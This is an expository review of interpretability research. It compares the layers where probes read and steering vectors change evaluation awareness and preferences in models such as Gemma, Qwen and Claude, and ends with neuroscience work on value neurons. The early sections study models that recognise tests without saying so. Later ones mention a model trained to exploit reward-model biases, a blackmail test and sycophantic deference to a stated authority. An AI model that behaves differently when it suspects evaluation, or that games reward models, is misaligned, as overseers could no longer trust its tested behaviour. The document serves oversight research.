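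The depth profiles were less consistent. In Nvidia's Nemotron 49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in the rest. In the other five models it peaked deeper, though the study places those peaks at middle-to-late depth in one passage and early-to-middle depth in another.

These results came from the last token of each prompt. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, Nemotron's middle and later layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, meaning that the probe tended to score the honesty tests as more deployment-like than the real conversations. The ranking ran the other way on the maths and trivia benchmarks used to set the probe's cut-off, so the direction of the signal depended on the benchmark.

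Nayan and colleagues report a median best layer 46% of the way up and conclude that models encode the distinction early. But across the 36 configurations they list, the best layer ranged from layer 1 to the last layer, and in 15 of them it was past the midpoint. Qwen3-14B peaked at layer 33 with its reasoning mode off and at layer 6 with it on, although the weights were the same. The best AUROC was just under 0.7 in both modes, and the average over all layers was slightly below 0.5.

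Changing the test prompts can also change the layer where probes peak. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, probes peaked at layer 16 on the Situational Awareness Dataset and at layer 47 on Devbunova's prompts. Both tests used the same network, so neither layer can be the only place where it stores evaluation awareness. Each peak shows where a particular direction best separated two particular sets of prompts.

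### Whether the model recognised the test

A model may not treat a benchmark prompt as a test, and a real user's question can look like one. The August study compared its probe scores with what the models wrote. Another language model rated each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of a suspected test). In every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the rating of the response was below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, even the strongest correlation was no better than with random directions.

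The models may have recognised many of the tests without mentioning them, or the probes may have detected something other than recognition. The written responses can't show which explanation is right.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a more direct label. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its final answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol then served as each prompt's label.

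The symbol appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions but on only 5% of HarmBench requests, although both are benchmarks. If the symbol is accurate, labels based on a prompt's source would be wrong for most of HarmBench. The HarmBench rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt included a statement that the interaction was an evaluation, so the symbol does not depend on layout alone. However, its appearance correlated with the original model's descriptions of prompts as looking like test questions (0.42), but not with that model's remarks about an intent to evaluate it (−0.09).

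Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They fitted ten linear probes to the original model, so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. It scored 0.850 and 0.794 on two of them but was close to chance on the others, at 0.527 and 0.512.

The score of 0.850 is also hard to interpret because the prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The probe may have detected little more than which of two templates a prompt used.

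The four probes built from contrastive prompts did worse, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One scored 0.931 on the two-template benchmark when the researchers read the activations just before the model's reasoning, but 0.427 when they read them at the start of that reasoning. The August study took its contrastive prompts from the same earlier work as some of these probes, yet its best layers all scored above 0.7. The studies used different models and prompts, but their results fit the idea that contrastive directions separate kinds of prompt better than they detect whether a model has recognised a test.

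The low scores could also mean that training had changed how the model encodes recognition, so probes fitted to the original model no longer worked. Donnelly and colleagues tested only one trained model. Two more flexible methods did not perform much better. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates how an activation affects the words a model is disposed to produce, had a median of 0.717. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632. For each method, the researchers report the best of many variants, so these medians are somewhat inflated.

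### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what its labels describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to read activations without choosing a property in advance. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector as ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error

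‖h − ĥ‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, which helped keep the descriptions readable. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

To measure unverbalized awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as aware if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations.

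The absolute rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If references to tests were scattered at random, a rate of 26% would require only about 0.6% of descriptions to contain one, and sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to 70%. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss awareness, as it did in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

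The format problem also arises here. The researchers counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark) as signs of awareness. But a model might represent that a question resembles a benchmark even when it represents the user as a student practising for an exam. Other descriptions, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", are stronger evidence of awareness. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across several tokens.

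The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way up, so its results do not show how representations vary with depth. The choice of layer mattered in a separate experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An autoencoder just before the midpoint produced descriptions that referred to reward models and their biases. Descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned particular biases, but not the reward models that connected them. With the autoencoder at the earlier layer, automated auditors identified the model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an autoencoder.

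A low rate of awareness at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a test. The information may be easier to read at another layer, or it may contribute so little to the vector that a short description leaves it out. Plotting a depth profile would require a separate autoencoder for each layer. For a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Differences between layers could also come from how well each autoencoder had trained.

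## Preference studies that both probe and intervene

Several research groups have both probed and steered preferences in the same model, and the best layer for probing usually differs from the best layer for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, a probe for preferences works best at layer 32, but steering along a probe's direction works best at layer 23. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best. How much this gap matters for locating preferences depends on its cause.

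### Three tests of an evaluative representation

To turn pairwise choices by Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B into utilities, Gilg and colleagues assumed that a task's appeal varies randomly from one choice to the next. If μ is its average appeal and σ is how much the appeal varies, the probability that the model picks task i over task j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The average μ is the task's utility. The researchers then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the residual stream at the end-of-turn token, a marker that closes the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

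The first of their three tests checked whether this vector predicts preferences. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. A probe could achieve this partly by recognising topics, such as harmful requests, so Gilg and colleagues also trained probes on 13 of 14 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. The comparison probe, which used a separate text encoder with 8 billion parameters, did worse in every case, especially on unseen topics. Topic alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but a much larger model may represent tasks more accurately than the encoder does, which could account for some of its lead.

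The second test is whether the probe's scores change with the model's evaluation. Adding a sentence such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt shifted the scores of tasks about cheese, and these shifts had a correlation of about 0.95 with the shifts in the model's choices. A probe could pass this test by detecting that a task matches a stated interest. A harder version used a maths problem about cheese, with a prompt that expressed a love of cheese and a dislike of maths, or the reverse. The prompt no longer determined which preference should take priority, but the scores still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

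In their best-known test, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play a cruel character who enjoys harm and is disgusted by constructive work. They took 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and followed every request with a prewritten response that complied. They then read the probe at the end of the response. Harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones by default, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. With the encoder's probe, harmful requests scored lower in both conditions, by 3.23 points by default and 1.01 points under the persona.

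The sign changed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the prewritten response. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the persona reduced the difference without reversing it. The encoder's score did reverse in another experiment, on true and false statements, when the prompt included an instruction to lie. A description of the conversation can therefore be enough to reverse the score, which makes the encoder's failure to reverse on harmful requests less decisive. The probe also predicted the evil persona's choices only weakly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the persona's utilities. This is still notable because the default model's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the persona's.

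All these personas came from prompts. When Gilg and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, a probe trained on the default model correlated at −0.10 with the new preferences, while a probe trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.71. Transfer worked better in a small Llama model with milder characters trained into its weights, such as sarcasm and humour. The Qwen result suggests that a probe from an ordinary version of a model may fail to detect a goal trained into it.

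The third test is steering. Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens that described one task and subtracted it from those that described the other:

h′ = h ± c · n · w

Here w is the preference vector scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer, and c is the strength. At layer 23 of Gemma, changing c from −0.06 to +0.06 raised the probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers selected the layer using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on a set of 150 pairs, only two of which were also in the first set, so selection is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

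Steering could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which suggests that the vector doesn't simply strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. However, Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that steering might make a task more salient. A model forced to choose between two tasks might pick whichever one stands out, regardless of how much it values either.

A vector can pass all three tests without being necessary for the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23. They suggest that many other directions also contribute to the choice. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–97% the same. A random direction should on average carry less relevant information, so this result is surprising, and it may mean that a random direction is not a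 neutral control here.

### Two depth profiles in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma. The probes' correlation with utility was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, and then declined slowly. The effect of steering was concentrated in a much narrower range, layers 17–26. When the researchers added each layer's own probe vector at that layer, the effect rose sharply from layer 17 and peaked at layer 23.

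Comparing only the two peaks misrepresents the gap. In a comparison with Qwen, Gilg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.874 for the layer they steered in Gemma, about as high as the 0.867 they report for their main probe at layer 32. Preferences are therefore easy to read where steering works best. Probing and steering results differ at the two ends of the network, where probes still find information about preferences but steering does little.

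In Qwen, the probe reached a correlation of 0.946 at layer 38, but steering there changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Making the added vector up to 40 times stronger did not increase the effect much. Gilg and colleagues point out that steering a single layer tends to be less effective in mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen.

The choice of layers may also have contributed. The pilot used ten pairs of tasks and tested layers 12, 24, 28, 33, 38 and 43 of 48. Steering worked in Gemma from 27% to 42% of the way up, which corresponds roughly to layers 13–20 in Qwen, and the pilot tested none of these. Relative depth is an unreliable guide across models, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether Qwen resists steering or the researchers steered it at the wrong layers.

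### Patience in a small Qwen model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, favours short-term or long-term outcomes. They used probes, activation patching and two sets of gradient-based estimates of how much each component affects the choice. All four methods pointed to layers 17–35.

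That range covers more than half of the network, so agreement on it is not very informative. The methods other than probing also agreed on a more specific location, the attention block at layer 24. However, the same block was important when the model only had to classify a time horizon as short or long, so it may carry information about time that the model uses for several purposes, including choosing.

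Probes for temporal preference were most accurate at layer 26, where they reached 99.2%. As a check, Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes for an unrelated variable, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. Those probes scored above 95% from layer 19 to layer 31, along a direction orthogonal to the one for temporal preference. The peak at layer 26 may therefore reflect how easy it is to read variables from those layers in general, more than anything specific to preferences.

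Steering worked best at layers 19–22. At layer 22, the most effective setting multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. The effect weakened gradually from layer 23 onwards, without a sharp boundary like the one in Gemma. Even in the weakest of the seven layers that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tabulate, the same steering strength roughly doubled the odds.

It is also unclear how much of a preference there was to steer. Without a deadline, the model's choices were stable when the researchers swapped the order of the options. But when the deadline was one to five years and the options were $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, the model chose the larger sum in 47–53% of cases, even though it would arrive too late. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options.

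### Emotions and activities in Claude

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), looked for emotion vectors rather than a preference vector. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors captured the emotion relevant to the text at hand, whether it belonged to the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

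The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. From its choices they calculated each activity's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71), and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

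Adding the blissful vector to an activity's tokens in the middle layers raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that increases the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 77%. Adding the hostile vector lowered the score by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preferences and how much it changed them was 0.85. This is good evidence that reading and steering can identify the same directions as important, even if they point to different layers.

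Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the experiments at different depths with the blissful and hostile vectors. The correlations with preference barely changed across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The steady correlations are not very surprising, because many of the activities contain words such as "attack", "defraud" and "thanked", and the same study found that early layers respond to the emotional tone of individual words. In one example, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of a painkiller, and the "terrified" vector distinguishes the two doses only in later layers. Early and late layers could therefore predict the same preferences for different reasons.

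### Pain and pleasure in Gemma 2

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, used a game in which Gemma 2 9B picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. In some versions picking 3 also brings pain, and in others picking 2 brings pleasure. Probes distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from layers 0 and 1.

A bag-of-words baseline scored an AUROC of 0.259, which Bianco and Shiller convert to 0.741 by reversing its predictions. But in the templates they describe, the word "pain" or "pleasure" should be enough for a perfect score. A result below chance on such an easy task suggests a problem with the baseline, so the probes' advantage over it means little. Bianco and Shiller also tested the probes on their training prompts. The intensity scales they list produce only a few dozen different prompts. With so few examples in a space with thousands of dimensions,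 a linear probe can fit almost any labels.

The study's most interesting result may be that probes could predict the intensity of pain from the model's activations, but the intensity hardly affected what the model chose. The best probes explained about 80% of the variance on their training prompts. The model almost never picked 3 once it came with any pain, even 1 on a scale of 10.

To steer the model, Bianco and Shiller added the difference between the average pleasure and pain activations at the last token. Adding this vector to the output of the attention block at layer 14 had the largest effect. It raised the model's score for "2" relative to "3" by 2.0, or lowered it by 2.2, from a starting difference of 1.25. At layer 13, adding the vector to the residual stream had the opposite of the intended effect. Small doses did almost nothing at any layer.

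Bianco and Shiller describe layer 14 as late, but it is only about a third of the way up the model's 42 layers, and they examined only layers 0–15. They compared residual stream steering only across layers 10–15 and steered few attention outputs. Layer 14 was therefore the best of a small set of sites, and steering might work better in higher layers.

### Why reading and steering favour different layers

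The table shows the layers at which each study obtained its best results.

| Study | Model | Best layers for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, 62 layers | 32, on a plateau from 26 to 35 | 23, within a range from 17 to 26 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | 26 | 19–22 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Little difference between layers | Middle layers |
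| Bianco and Shiller | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers (0–15 examined) | 0–1 for pain or pleasure, 10–15 for numerical intensity | 14 |

One possible reason for the gap is that researchers read one token and steer another. In the three-layer model described earlier, this difference was enough to create a gap. Gilg and colleagues got one depth profile by reading the end-of-turn token of a prompt with one task, and the other by steering the tokens that described each task in a prompt with two tasks.

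To help test this explanation, they also gave Gemma a pair of tasks in one order, saved the activation at the end-of-turn token, and pasted it into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. If the model then changed its choice to match the first run, the token must have carried information about that choice. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices at layers 28–34, and had almost no effect again from layer 35.

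At the end-of-turn token, the layers where patching works fall almost entirely within the plateau where probes do best. This suggests that in Gemma the task tokens influence the choice up to about layer 26, by which point attention has carried the result to the end-of-turn token, and that the tokens that start the answer then get it from there before layer 35. A large part of the gap in Gemma comes from comparing an early stage of this process at one token with a later stage at another.

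However, the patch replaces the whole activation, not just the part along the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues patched all layers but replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones, the share of choices that changed fell from 84% to 31%. The remaining changes can't reflect a preference for a particular task, and they suggest that the token also carries an instruction to pick whichever task is in a given position. Steering the end-of-turn token along the preference vector, one layer at a time, would show more directly whether later stages still use a measure of value or only a finished choice.

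Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B. At layer 31, the representations of prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the token that ends the user's message. They separated clearly over the next three tokens, which introduce the model's response. This supports the idea that a model's choice forms at the boundary between turns.

Token position cannot explain the gap in Claude, because Sofroniew and colleagues read from and steered the same tokens in the activity descriptions. They suggest that attention heads in the middle layers use the emotional tone of each option to attend to the preferred one. Changing the option's tokens in later layers would then be too late to affect the choice, as in the three-layer model. This account also fits Gemma's end-of-turn token, where patching stops working at layer 35 but preferences remain easy to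 read well beyond it.

This explains why steering fails in late layers, but not why it fails in early ones, since a vector added early should still be in the residual stream when the middle layers read it. In Gemma, the likely reason is that the representation of value changes format between layers. Gilg and colleagues found that the probe vectors from layers 2–17 were nearly orthogonal to those from layers 29–59. If the middle layers read value along a different direction from the early probe's vector, adding that vector will have little effect. Injecting the vector from layer 23 at layer 5 would test this. If it changed the model's choices, the early layers would be suitable places to intervene, and the original failure would be due to the vector.

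Work on a much simpler network shows that steering can succeed in an early layer where a probe fails. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small image-processing network to collect three keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Probes identified the agent's current target with 99% accuracy in the third layer but did no better than chance in the first. When the researchers placed all four objects in a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in the fourth layer sent it to the green key instead in up to 94% of trials. But steering it to the gem worked best in the first layer, where it succeeded in half of the trials, compared with 3% in the fourth.

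In the first layer, several channels (sets of units that apply the same filter across the image) detected individual objects with more than 90% accuracy, but a probe on the whole layer could not identify the current target. In later layers, the target became harder to read, while the direction of the agent's next move became easier to read. Arghal and colleagues found a similar change in a language model as it prepared to move through a grid. A goal may therefore become harder to read because the network has already turned it into an action.

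Steering can also produce misleading profiles by pushing activations outside their normal range, where a change in behaviour may reveal little about how the model usually chooses. This is a concern in the Claude study, where the steering vectors had half the average length of the residual stream vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues used the blissful vector at that strength and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about "making someone's day brighter" and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in Elo scores may therefore have come from the model misreading the activity rather than from a stronger preference for it.

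The concern also applies to the two smaller models. The most effective strength in Qwen3-4B was 50, and output quality deteriorated at 60. In Gemma 2, the pleasure vector had an effect only at large doses. Bianco and Shiller recognise that such doses may take the model away from its usual activations.

A fixed dose can also shift the steering peak, because residual stream vectors lengthen with depth and the same addition becomes a smaller proportion of the total. If Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not rescale the dose at each layer, this could account for some of the decline after layer 22. Gilg and colleagues did rescale it, so the narrow range in Gemma needs another explanation.

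Steering outside the normal range is least likely to explain the main result in Gemma 3. The added vector was only 6% as long as the average residual stream vector, the responses remained coherent, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. However, since removing the vector hardly changed Gemma's choices, adding it may still work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### A search that found no stable site

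Researchers do not always find a layer where an intervention works. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a model's tendency to defer to authority. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the statement but switched to the professor's answer with it.

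To find where the statement had its effect, Li and colleagues patched activations from the run without it into the run with it. If m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the professor's answer, the share of the original preference that a patch restores is

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

They compared this share between questions where the model had changed its answer and similar questions where it had not. A site that carries the professor's influence should show more restoration in the first group.

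Only one of Li and colleagues' seven tests, a scan of six layers and 24 token positions, found such a difference. Some of those 144 combinations should look promising by chance. The difference disappeared when they patched the selected sites together, and also when they tested sites on questions they hadn't used to choose them. Few of the preference studies above tested their locations this strictly.

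Li and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out a mechanism, since the influence may be spread across many sites or their methods may have missed it. The scan covered only the last 24 tokens before the answer, but the professor's opinion comes at the start of the prompt. In Gemma, steering the task tokens almost completely controlled the choice, yet a similar scan would have missed those tokens if they came before the last 24 positions. The DeepSeek model also wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and 73% of the reasoning texts they checked mentioned the professor. Some of the influence may pass through that text, and patching a single site would miss that part.

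## Value signals in the brain and in language models

Neuroscientists looked for value in the brain long before anyone looked for it in language models. They found activity in many regions that follows an animal's preferences, but silencing one of those regions sometimes didn't change what the animal chose. They also learned that a common test for value neurons can pick out neurons unrelated to value. A recent claim to have found "value neurons" in language models faces some of the same problems.

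### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just behind the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons there whose firing varied with how much a monkey valued the juice on offer, regardless of what the monkey saw or how it had to move to choose. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups of neurons in this region: offer value cells, chosen value cells and chosen juice cells.

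Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, and it picks six drops of B over one drop of A. An offer value cell for juice A signals the value of one drop of A, even though the monkey turned it down. A chosen value cell signals the value of six drops of B, which equals that of two drops of A. A chosen juice cell signals only that the monkey picked B. Offer values are the input to the decision and the other two variables are its outcome, so Ballesta and colleagues suspect that the comparison happens in the same region as these cells.

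Offer value cells fit the idea from economics that a decision-maker compares unlike goods by converting them into a common currency. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) describes a possible "embarrassment of riches" that would make it hard to locate value in a single region. Other groups had found value-related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum (a deep structure that receives many dopamine inputs), motor areas and even the visual cortex.

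Stott and Redish consider three explanations. Several regions might perform the same computation, but they think this unlikely because the signals differ subtly. In one monkey study and one rat study, for example, value-related activity appeared earlier in the ventral striatum than in the frontal regions. Value might instead adjust signals that serve another purpose, as when a neuron that detects a visual stimulus fires more because the stimulus predicts a reward. Or the brain might have several decision-making systems that compute value differently and control behavior in different tasks.

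They also point out that neurons often stay active in tasks that don't need them. Some neurons in the hippocampus signal where a rat is, even in tasks that a rat can perform without a hippocampus. A decoder would find the rat's location in their activity, much as a probe can find information in a layer even if the network never uses that information.

### Value or the state of the task

Some neuroscientists doubt that representing value is the orbitofrontal cortex's main function. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) contrasts value theory with task state theory, on which the region represents the states an animal can be in during the current task and how its actions lead from one to another. In a game where either the left or the right object hides food, "left is good now" and "right is good now" are two states. An animal that can tell them apart can switch its choice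 quickly when the food moves.

Critics of value theory base their main argument on the effects of damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions are as good as healthy monkeys at learning which new objects bring rewards, and they remember the associations they learned before the damage. This is hard to explain if the region stores or computes the value of options. Orbitofrontal neurons also signal which rule applies in a sorting task, which is information about the task rather than about value.

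Padoa-Schioppa defends his view by distinguishing value in learning from value in choice. The animals in his experiments had already learned what each symbol meant, so he considers evidence about learning irrelevant to how they choose. Task state theory also has trouble explaining some evidence, because monkeys with large orbitofrontal lesions can still follow a strategy that nothing on the screen indicates. Barack describes a partial compromise, in which the orbitofrontal cortex sets or updates the values of task states.

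Recordings from the juice task are poorly suited to settling this dispute. Once a monkey knows the symbols, the offers on the screen largely determine each option's value, so a neuron that represents the offers may also correlate with their values. The same problem applies to preference probes in language models.

### Silencing the region and stimulating it

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) tested whether rats need the medial orbitofrontal cortex to choose between foods. They gave neurons there a light-activated protein that suppresses firing, then offered six rats choices between different numbers of flavoured pellets, such as banana and bacon. From these choices they calculated the indifference point, the ratio of pellets at which a rat prefers neither option.

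The average indifference point was about 1.65 with the light on or off, and the experiment could have detected a shift of around a tenth. With the light on, choices were no noisier and stayed consistent across pairs of foods. For example, a rat that valued one pellet of A as much as two of B, and one of B as much as two of C, would still value one of A as much as about four of C.

This null result could mean that the light failed to silence the neurons. To check, Gardner and colleagues gave four of the rats a second task, in which each pellet required more lever presses than the last, and the same light made the rats give up sooner. In an earlier study, they had silenced the lateral part of the region, and that also left choices between foods unchanged.

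Ballesta and colleagues stimulated the region instead. Their monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other and then looked towards the one they wanted. During one of the offers, the researchers passed a very weak current of 5 to 15 microamps through the orbitofrontal cortex on half the trials. Apart from a term for the order of the offers, they modelled the choices as

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

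where q_A and q_B are the amounts of each juice. The ratio at which the monkey is indifferent is exp(−a₀/a₁), and a₁ measures how sharply its choices change on either side of that ratio.

Applying current during the second offer lowered a₁, meaning the monkeys chose less consistently, but it didn't systematically change the indifference point, so they valued the juices much as before. Current during the first offer had no such effect. Since the monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing the second, Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region contributes to the comparison. In an earlier experiment, the same group biased the monkeys' choices with currents of 25 microamps or more, and they attribute this bias to changes in the offer values.

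The rat and monkey results are compatible if several circuits contribute to a choice. Suppose that three regions each estimate how much better A is than B, and that the choice depends on the average of their estimates, which are all +2. If one region is silenced and drops out of the average, the average is still +2. But if a current pushes one region's estimate to −4, the average falls to 0 and the animal is equally likely to choose A or B. Stimulation can therefore show that disturbing a region affects a choice even when silencing shows that the choice doesn't need the region.

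Gardner and colleagues favour this kind of parallel processing. They also suggest that well-trained rats may not need the orbitofrontal cortex for familiar choices but might need it for new ones. However, parallel circuits don't fully explain an experiment cited by Ballesta and colleagues, in which silencing the orbitofrontal cortex of mice disrupted their choices and the mice fell back on habits such as licking on the same side. Simultaneous recordings confirmed that the region was largely shut down in the mice, whereas the evidence of silencing in the rats came from brain slices and the lever task. The studies also used different tasks, so it isn't clear why their results disagree.

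Parallel pathways could also explain why removing Gemma 3's preference vector changed so few of its choices.

### How slow drift creates false value neurons

Researchers also dispute whether the striatum contains neurons that represent action values, which are the rewards an animal expects from particular actions, such as turning left. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argue in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that none of the studies they reviewed had ruled out two ways that other neurons could be mistaken for action-value neurons.

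In a typical study, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the chance of reward for each action changes between blocks of trials. The researchers use the animal's choices and rewards to estimate an action value Q for each action. Each time the animal takes an action, they update that action's value:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(R − Q(old))

where R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. They then test whether a neuron's spike count on each trial depends on Q₁ or Q₂. If the relationship is significant for exactly one of them, the neuron counts as an action-value neuron.

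Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and independently of the task. They also applied it to recordings from unrelated experiments, after matching the trials to action values from simulated sessions. Just under 10% of the neurons should have passed by chance.

| Neurons tested | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
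| Simulated neurons that do encode an action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons with randomly drifting firing rates | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, matched with unrelated values | 43% |

The error comes from treating every trial as independent evidence. Suppose a neuron fires more and more during a session because the animal is getting tired, and one action happens to be rewarded more towards the end. Over 174 trials, the average session length in the simulations, the firing rate and the reward for that action rise together, and the test shows a strong relationship. But both change slowly, so this is closer to a single coincidence than to 174 separate observations. Longer sessions don't solve the problem, because a smaller effect then counts as significant, as if every extra trial had added new evidence.

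The second source of error is policy, the probability of choosing each action. An animal can learn a policy without estimating any values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with a single internal variable W, which sets the probability of choosing the first action to 1/(1 + e^(−W)) and rises or falls in response to rewards. This learner never computes an action value, but researchers could still estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from its behaviour.

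A neuron that follows the learner's policy should correlate with both action-value estimates, in opposite directions. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of the two correlations is significant, so the standard test classified 38% of policy neurons as action-value neurons. Adding the animal's choice to the regression, a precaution many studies take, lowered this only to 36%.

### Two remedies and a reply

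Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose a permutation test to deal with drift. It compares how well a neuron's activity fits the action values from its own session with how well it fits those from sessions on other days. A neuron that drifts for unrelated reasons should fit other sessions about as well as its own. In simulations, drifting neurons passed this test only at the rate expected by chance.

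In a reanalysis of 214 neurons from the rat basal ganglia, the standard test classified 32% as action-value neurons and the permutation test only 3.6%. The permutation test is less sensitive, so some of the neurons it excluded may still be related to action value. In simulations, it identified only 29% of the neurons that encoded an action value, compared with 42% for the standard test.

One proposed way to separate action value from policy is to vary the reward probabilities of the two actions at random from trial to trial, with a cue for each combination. Researchers can then test whether each neuron's activity follows the sum and the difference of the two probabilities. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, while an action-value neuron should follow both. With this design, the test correctly identified 32% of true action-value neurons. It also misclassified 5% of simulated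 policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons as action-value neurons.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing recordings from several brain regions in 27 rats. They argue that the permutation test was too strict for their experiments. The better option always changed sides between blocks, so the action values in one session were often correlated with those in another. The activity of a true action-value neuron could therefore also fit the action values from the wrong session well.

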